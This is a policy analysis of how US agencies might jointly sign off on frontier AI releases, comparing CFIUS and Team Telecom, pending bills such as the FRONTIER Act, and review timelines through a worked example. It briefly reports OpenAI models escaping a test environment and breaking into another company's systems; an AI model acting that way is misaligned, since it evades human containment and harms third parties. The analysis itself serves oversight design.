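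The two cases from June are good evidence that the government could influence a release without a licensing law, but weaker evidence about the finished framework, which did not yet exist. A clearer test would be whether a large developer could decline a review and release its model without retaliation. Several such cases would make it easier to believe that review is voluntary. If every major developer accepts every request for delay, the agencies' informal agreement could matter as much as a legal sign-off, without CFIUS's deadlines.

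### Bills that would make review mandatory

Just Security has argued that the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory licensing system without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress. Members of Congress have proposed several such laws. None appears to have been enacted, and the proposals differ greatly on which department should be in charge.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers would have to take part if they used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model. Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the fines at $1 million or more per day. A computing threshold is easier to check than the executive order's test of cyber capability, and developers would know early whether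 it applied to them. But it could miss a dangerous model trained efficiently and include a larger one that posed little risk.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. Its purpose is federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports that the bill would put this oversight in a civilian-led framework. Representative Lori Trahan, its co-sponsor, argues that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian-led framework would be a large change from the 2026 order, which lets the head of an intelligence agency set the threshold for coverage.

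The AI Kill Switch Act would deal with emergencies rather than routine releases. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a sponsor, says Homeland Security could order companies to act against AI systems that might cause catastrophic harm, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The department could draw on their knowledge, but neither could veto its orders, which makes sense when a delay of hours matters. The bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into another company's systems.

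In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The American AI Security Act followed a few days later, on September 18. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, lists it among the bills with a mandatory requirement, but it seems to have received little other coverage.

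A mandatory review would make the agencies' disagreements more important, whichever department Congress chose. Under the 2026 order, a developer can in principle release a model while officials are still arguing. If the law required approval first, the developer would have to wait, and would need to know who could settle the dispute and by what date.

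## How to design agency sign-off for an AI release

Executive Order 14409 leaves open most of the choices that determine how long a joint review takes. On August 4, 2026, two months after President Trump signed it, five Democratic senators were still asking which agencies and officials made decisions about releasing models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) mentions seven bodies that might have a role, including the Commerce Department and the National Security Council. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) called the administration's oversight "unpredictable" when it announced the letter.

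### Who decides, who advises and who leads

In the simplest arrangement, one agency decides after consulting the others. This is quick, and everyone knows who is responsible, but nobody can stop the agency from making a mistake. The alternatives are a small panel that votes, like Team Telecom, or a large committee that seeks consensus, like CFIUS. Each extra vote brings another kind of expertise to the decision, but the developer also has to wait for another agency.

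Three voting agencies are probably enough for an AI release if the designer chooses them well. One should be able to test models, and another should know the systems an attacker would target, such as power grids. The third should be responsible for the harm that delay causes, a role no agency has on Team Telecom's panel. The NSA, CISA and Commerce would roughly fit these roles. Other agencies could advise, with a right to submit evidence and get a written answer. In Team Telecom an advisor's objection can add a month, so a 30-day review would have to give advisors a much shorter period, perhaps three days.

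The designer must also choose whether the agency that sets the standard should apply it. Strictly, the 2026 order gives the NSA Director only the job of setting the threshold, but Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that it gives the Director both jobs, which leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch errors. CFIUS offers a partial model for separating the two jobs, because the Director of National Intelligence assesses the threat but has no vote on the deal. An AI testing body could report its results without voting on the release.

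One agency should run the case and speak for the government, as the lead agency does in both committees. CFIUS can match the lead to the deal, so that Defense handles a missile supplier and Energy a reactor company. This matching works badly for a general-purpose model, which might be able to both find software flaws and help design a biological virus, so an AI review probably needs a permanent lead.

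Congress seems to be moving towards putting AI oversight in the Commerce Department. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three main bills on advanced AI and found that all of them would create a new regulator there. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would make the rules, receive incident reports and license private organisations to verify developers' safety work. Giving one official all these duties makes it easy to hold that official responsible, but the official needs staff to do the work. The title of one commentary, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, is a complaint about this.

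The lead agency also needs some independence. According to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, staff at Commerce's testing centre were reporting informally to a White House office in November. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. White House involvement could settle disputes faster, but testers may find it harder to report an unwelcome result to political staff. Congress requires CFIUS to protect the independence of its intelligence analysis, and an AI law could require the same protection for test results.

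### What starts the clock

The review clock could start when the developer hands over the model, or when an official decides that the submission is complete. Starting at the handover prevents an agency from postponing day 1, but a developer could submit a model that testers can't get to work. An official could wait for a working model before starting the clock, but this allows the delay seen in Team Telecom, where questions can go on for months before the 120 days begin.

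A compromise is to publish a list of what the developer must provide, such as working access to the model, its safeguards and the company's own test results. The lead agency would have two business days to name anything missing. If it named nothing, the review clock would count from the day the developer handed over the materials. Later questions would stop the clock only if the developer took longer than a fixed time to answer.

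The rules also have to cover a model that changes during the review. If every change restarted the clock, developers would have a reason not to fix flaws that testers found, but if no change did, a developer could substitute a very different model on day 29. It seems better to restart the clock for a newly trained model and to allow a fixed extension, perhaps seven days, to retest a repaired safeguard. The FCC is stricter with Team Telecom, whose 120-day clock doesn't restart even after a major amendment, but a telecommunications company's new owner is easier to assess quickly than a new model.

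A developer first has to know whether the review applies to its model. Heifetz and Grotto (2025), in *CFIUS and the “America First” Investment Policy*, estimate that CFIUS could review more than 10,000 transactions a year, although it reviews only 300 to 500 and intervenes in a few dozen. They think the system's largest burden is probably the time and legal fees that companies spend working out whether they need to file. Investors also commonly keep their stakes below 10 percent because that is a relevant threshold for CFIUS jurisdiction.

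Heifetz practises CFIUS law, and he and Grotto consulted dozens of other lawyers, so the paper mostly reflects the experience of companies under review. Its remedy, that CFIUS publish its decisions on which deals it covers with the names removed, would still suit AI. An AI reviewer could do the same for models, which would be especially useful if the threshold itself had to stay classified. Developers might still design models to fall just below the threshold, as investors do with their stakes.

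### What one objection does, and who ends the dispute

An agency's objection could be recorded without affecting the release, delay the release for more testing, or block it. CFIUS uses the second option at the end of its first period, when one member can force an investigation. That is a good model for AI because it lets an agency delay a release over a concern it cannot yet prove, without letting it block the release permanently.

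The extra time should be short, and the agency should have to justify it. The FCC's proposed cable exemption would require an objecting agency to identify a credible concern about the particular applicant. An AI rule could go further and require the agency to name the test it wants and the result that would satisfy it. For example, an agency could get more time to find out whether a model can disable a water plant's alarms, but not because it was generally uncomfortable with the model.

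The rank of the official who signs off also matters. Heifetz and Grotto propose that CFIUS offer companies conditions only if the deputy secretaries of the lead agencies agree that the conditions are necessary and narrowly tailored. This would discourage casual demands, but deputy secretaries are busy, and waiting for two of them could use up much of a 30-day review. An AI release review could instead let a senior technical official raise the first objection, and require a deputy secretary's personal approval only if the agency wanted to go beyond the short extension.

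Someone then has to end the dispute by a fixed date. CFIUS gives the President 15 days, which would be half of the AI review window. A panel of three can vote within a day or two. If the vote is split, the lead agency could notify the President and wait perhaps three days in case the President wants to intervene. This would keep the best feature of Team Telecom's system and take a small fraction of the time.

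A court could make the decision instead. The original version of the FRONTIER Act would have let an attorney general go to court if a private verifier found a product too dangerous to release, according to the Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. A judge would be more independent of the White House than any agency and would normally give public reasons. But a judge would need time to understand the evidence, some of it classified, and the losing side could appeal. Courts seem better suited to reviewing a decision afterwards than to making it within 30 days.

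### Whether silence means release or hold

If the deadline passes without a decision, the rules could either let the developer release the model or make it keep waiting. Automatic release makes the agencies responsible for finishing on time, but a model could reach the public before its review is complete because one office was short of staff. An automatic hold prevents this, but lets any agency whose signature is required block a model by doing nothing.

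Neither committee has a clear rule for missed deadlines. If CFIUS misses one, the deal is neither approved nor prohibited. The FCC may act without Team Telecom's advice but usually waits for it. In practice both systems tend to cause delay, while the 2026 AI order, at least on paper, tends to allow release.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would by default bar developers from releasing an advanced AI system until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The ban would include open-source release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

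The default should probably depend on whether anyone could undo the release. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic showed in June 2026, so automatic release is tolerable. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, a hold is the safer default. The hold should still expire after a set time unless a named official renews it in writing. Otherwise, the agencies could avoid a difficult decision indefinitely. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, similarly lists stronger safeguards for irreversible release separately from a general power to stop a model.

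### Lost funding, and checks after release

In 2026, one department's funding lapse held up every CFIUS case for 76 days. That delay might be acceptable for a factory sale, but an AI model under review could be out of date before a pause that long ended.

If an agency loses its funding, a designer could pause the whole review, continue without that agency, or temporarily give its vote to another agency. Pausing would keep the agency's expertise in the review but delay the decision. A fairly cheap solution is to pay reviewers from fees or other money that doesn't depend on each year's budget. If that fails, the review could continue, and the missing agency could ask to reopen the case within 30 days of regaining funding. Reopening would do little once a model's weights are published, so a limited pause makes more sense for releases that include weights.

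Conditions need similar planning, because monitoring can easily fall behind, as it seems to have done at CFIUS. AI reviewers have an advantage, since an official can check from a desk whether a hosted model still refuses a dangerous request by sending it that request. Promises about what happens inside the company, such as who can copy the weights, are harder to check.

A developer could pay a private auditor to do this work. Heifetz and Grotto want CFIUS to set standards for the outside monitors and auditors it already uses. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Paid auditors add staff that the government lacks, but they may be reluctant to upset a client. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the first version of the FRONTIER Act would require the Government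 Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether the auditors were still independent. The bill would also give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of the 15 days in an earlier proposal.

Whoever does the checking, each condition should come with a named checker, enough money and an end date.

### Three calendars for the same model

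The dates and figures in this example are assumptions. A developer gives the government access to a new model on April 1 and plans to release it on May 1, which is day 30. On day 12, testers report that they can bypass a safeguard and get help attacking industrial equipment. The developer fixes the safeguard by day 22.

On day 24, CISA objects because nobody has tried the repaired safeguard on the software that runs water plants. It wants 14 days of tests, which start at once and end on day 38, having found nothing wrong. The developer offers to block all questions about water plants until the tests end. CISA thinks users could get around the block, but every other agency is satisfied with it.

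In the first calendar, a lead agency decides after consulting the others. It hears CISA's argument, accepts the developer's offer on day 27 and lets the release go ahead. In the second, three agencies vote, and CISA loses two to one on day 28. In the third, nine agencies must reach consensus. Eight would clear the model, but CISA maintains its objection, so all nine wait for the tests and then take four days to read the results and sign.

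| | Lead agency consults | Majority of three | Consensus among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the objection on day 24 | Lead must consider it | Three agencies vote | No clearance until CISA agrees |
| Decision | Day 27 | Day 28 | Day 42 |
| Release | May 1 (day 30) | May 1 (day 30) | May 13 (day 42) |
| Extra tests unfinished at release | 8 of 14 days | 8 of 14 days | None |
| Condition on release | Block on water-plant questions | Block on water-plant questions | None needed |

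The first two calendars end on the same date with the same tests unfinished, but CISA had to persuade the lead agency under the first rule and either of the other two voters under the second. If it had persuaded one of those two voters, the panel would have waited for the tests until at least May 9.

The third calendar assumes that the developer must wait for clearance. If the developer could instead release the model whenever the agencies had not decided by the deadline, it could do so on May 1, while the nine agencies were still arguing. Eight days of tests would be unfinished, as in the other calendars, but the model would also have no block on water-plant questions, because the agencies had not agreed on any conditions. A consensus rule with automatic release could therefore be the least safe arrangement here. If the dispute went to the President on day 30, with 15 days to decide as under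 CFIUS, the release could move to May 16.

Whether the 12 extra days are worthwhile depends on what the tests might find. Suppose the tests had a 5 percent chance of revealing a flaw serious enough to stop the release. Waiting would then make sense if the harm it prevented was more than 240 times the value of having the model for one day (12 ÷ 0.05). For a hosted model, the government could order a withdrawal on day 38, so waiting would prevent only the harm from eight days of use. For published weights, waiting might prevent years of harm, so a much smaller chance of a flaw would justify it.

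A staged release would make the choice easier. If trusted partners got the model on May 1 and the public got it six weeks later, CISA's tests would finish long before most people had it. An objection could then delay the public release while hospitals and power companies started using the model to find their own weaknesses.

### How far the comparison with the two committees holds

CFIUS studies an owner's records and tries to predict what the owner will do. AI reviewers can run the system and see what it does, and a second team can repeat the experiment. This favours having fewer agencies decide and more teams test. Nine agencies that read the same test report will all miss the problems that the tests missed. A second team that designs its own attacks might find some of those problems, even if it has no vote.

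Another reason to give fewer agencies a vote is that the model can change during the review. A factory under CFIUS review is usually much the same on day 80 as on day 1, but in the example the developer replaced a safeguard on day 22. Every agency with a vote would then have to consider whether its earlier conclusion still held, and the more agencies there are, the more likely one of them is to sign off on the old version.

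New versions make this worse. If a developer released one every six weeks, a 42-day review would finish just as the next version was ready. Five such developers would require about 43 reviews a year, far fewer than CFIUS handles, but each would need the same few specialists. Reviewers could save much of that effort by testing only what had changed and doing a full review only when a model could do something clearly new.

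Few agencies employ people who can test an advanced model, which is another reason to keep the number of votes small. But the relevant knowledge is spread across agencies. The NSA understands cyberattacks, the Energy Department's laboratories understand nuclear weapons, and health agencies understand dangerous viruses. More agencies should therefore contribute, and in some cases an agency that knows something the others don't should have a stronger role. For example, if only the health agencies could recognise a recipe for a dangerous virus, a majority of the NSA, CISA and Commerce should not be able to ignore them easily. A right to demand a short extension on biological questions would give the health agencies that protection without adding a permanent vote.

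Delaying an AI release can do harm that delaying a company sale seldom does, because the model may also be a defensive tool. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief time in which AI can give defenders an advantage over attackers. OpenAI sells access to such models, so it benefits from this argument, but the basic point is sound. A long review of a model that finds software flaws leaves those flaws unrepaired for longer. This is a reason to require sign-off from fewer agencies, or to give defenders early access while the remaining agencies finish their reviews.

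Early access raises the problem of who counts as a defender. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If officials choose without published criteria, a hospital that gets no access cannot tell whether it failed a security test or lacked contacts in Washington.

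The case for requiring more agencies to agree is clearest when a developer plans to release a model's weights. A President can make a company sell an American business it has already bought, but nobody can recall every copy of published weights. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. When a mistake would be permanent, a second or third agency's agreement is worth some delay, provided the extra agencies examine the evidence themselves.

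Some dangers appear before a release review would start, however many agencies take part. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge during development. For example, OpenAI's models escaped during an internal test. CFIUS has a similar gap with unreported deals, but it can at least look for them. To close the gap in AI, reviewers would need access to models while companies are still building and using them internally.

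### What other people have proposed

The Federation of American Scientists proposal would make fairly small changes to the 2026 order. The Defense Department would choose federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models independently. These centres operate under agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when the government approves cloud computing services for its own use. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

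This fits the case for adding testers without adding deciders. Liu accepts that an extra assessor takes time and money but thinks this is manageable, because the centres already have secure facilities and Defense contracts. Those contracts also make the centres less independent of the government than of the developers. In a 30-day review, the centres would need to test the model at the same time as the NSA, because if they waited for it to finish, there might be no time left to fix any problems they found.

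In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that Congress should create a single agency for AI security reviews. The agency would have emergency powers designed for AI, proper funding, safeguards against capture by industry, and eventually agreements to recognise allies' reviews. Rasser's main evidence is the 18-day restriction on Anthropic's models, when the government had only blunt tools and no standard way to check Amazon's claims.

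Critics might reply that companies or politicians would soon control such an agency. Rasser argues that companies already have too much influence, because in June one company's unchecked claims about another's product led to a government order. That is a strong criticism of the existing system, but it doesn't show that a new agency would do better. A single agency is also the easiest kind of reviewer to capture, since a lobbyist has to win over only one set of officials. Giving its head a fixed term and publishing the reasons for its decisions would help.

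*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in November, has no named author. It proposes a hazard scale for AI like the ones for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree within six months on the levels and the safeguards each one requires. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, and check the safeguards as the companies built them.

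The framework's most useful idea is to have many agencies agree on the rules once instead of on every release. Team Telecom does something similar with its standard mitigation measures. Examiners inside the companies would also find many problems before any 30-day clock started. But six months is very little time for so many agencies to settle how dangerous each kind of model is. The framework also gives the examiners no stated power to hold a release and names nobody to settle their disputes with the company. Examiners who spend years in one company may also come to share its views.

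The newest bills go further. Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues explain that it would require approval before each release of an advanced model, based on checks by independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

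*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises that the SAFE AI Act will provide due process along with strong oversight. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. A company that released a version every six weeks would release 13 in that time.

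As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the three bills each rely mainly on one department instead of copying CFIUS. This would avoid most of the delays caused by disagreements between agencies, but it would also leave other departments with less power to correct Commerce when it was wrong.

Mandatory testing also has support outside Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate in September asking for binding standards and independent evaluation before deployment. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), Microsoft, which has AI products of its own, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It proposes that the government start with more information, testing and safeguards, and add stronger restrictions only if necessary. A range of measures like this would make any voting rule work better, because agencies that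 can't agree to block a model may still agree to limit it.

### The case against a mandatory hold

Some people who want more oversight still oppose making every advanced model wait. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act because private specialists would do most of the checking and Commerce would intervene only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. It thinks the industry's specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government, and that detailed technical standards in a statute would go out of date. Under this approach, a harmless model would not have to wait for an overworked official. But someone would have to recognise an imminent risk in time, which may be hard without a government test before release.

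Others would start with ordinary security. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, point out that long-standing security practices already apply to recent breaches by AI systems. This doesn't rule out a hold, but a government with a limited budget might prevent more harm by getting companies to contain their test systems properly than by paying nine agencies to read the same results.

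Opponents also worry about competition with China. *After Mythos*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that Chinese AI was seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Thirty days is about an eighth of that lead, but delaying a release by thirty days would shrink the lead by less than that, because the company can keep using the model in its own research and start work on the next one. The lead would shrink much more if the review also stopped internal use.

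The burden on small developers may be a better objection. Heifetz and Grotto believe a CFIUS review can use up a significant part of the money a start-up has raised. Stan reported that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview of its AI framework, so the companies that had read the rules were mostly large ones. A mandatory hold with secret rules would give those companies a bigger advantage. Publishing the procedure would reduce that advantage, and exempting models that add little to what is already available would reduce it further.

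These objections mostly concern models in which nobody has yet found a danger. People disagree much less about emergencies, since even the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce suspend a model. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the government should have to examine a model before release, and whether the developer should have to wait. A short mandatory test with automatic release of hosted models would meet much of the demand for scrutiny. It would not satisfy those who think any compulsory review will grow longer, and Team Telecom's history gives them some reason to worry.

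### A checklist for judging a proposal

- Can every agency with a vote test the model, or does it know something the other voters don't?
- Is at least one voter responsible for the harm that delay would do?
- Can officials postpone day 1 by asking more questions?
- Must an objecting agency name the test it wants, and how much time does its objection buy?
- Who ends a dispute, and on what day?
- Does silence at the deadline mean release or hold, and is the rule stricter for published weights?
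- Does the review restart when the developer repairs a flaw?
- Can defenders get early access under published criteria?
- Can the review continue if one agency loses its funding?
- Who checks each condition after release, and who pays for it?
- Will the government publish how long its reviews take and how often agencies disagree?
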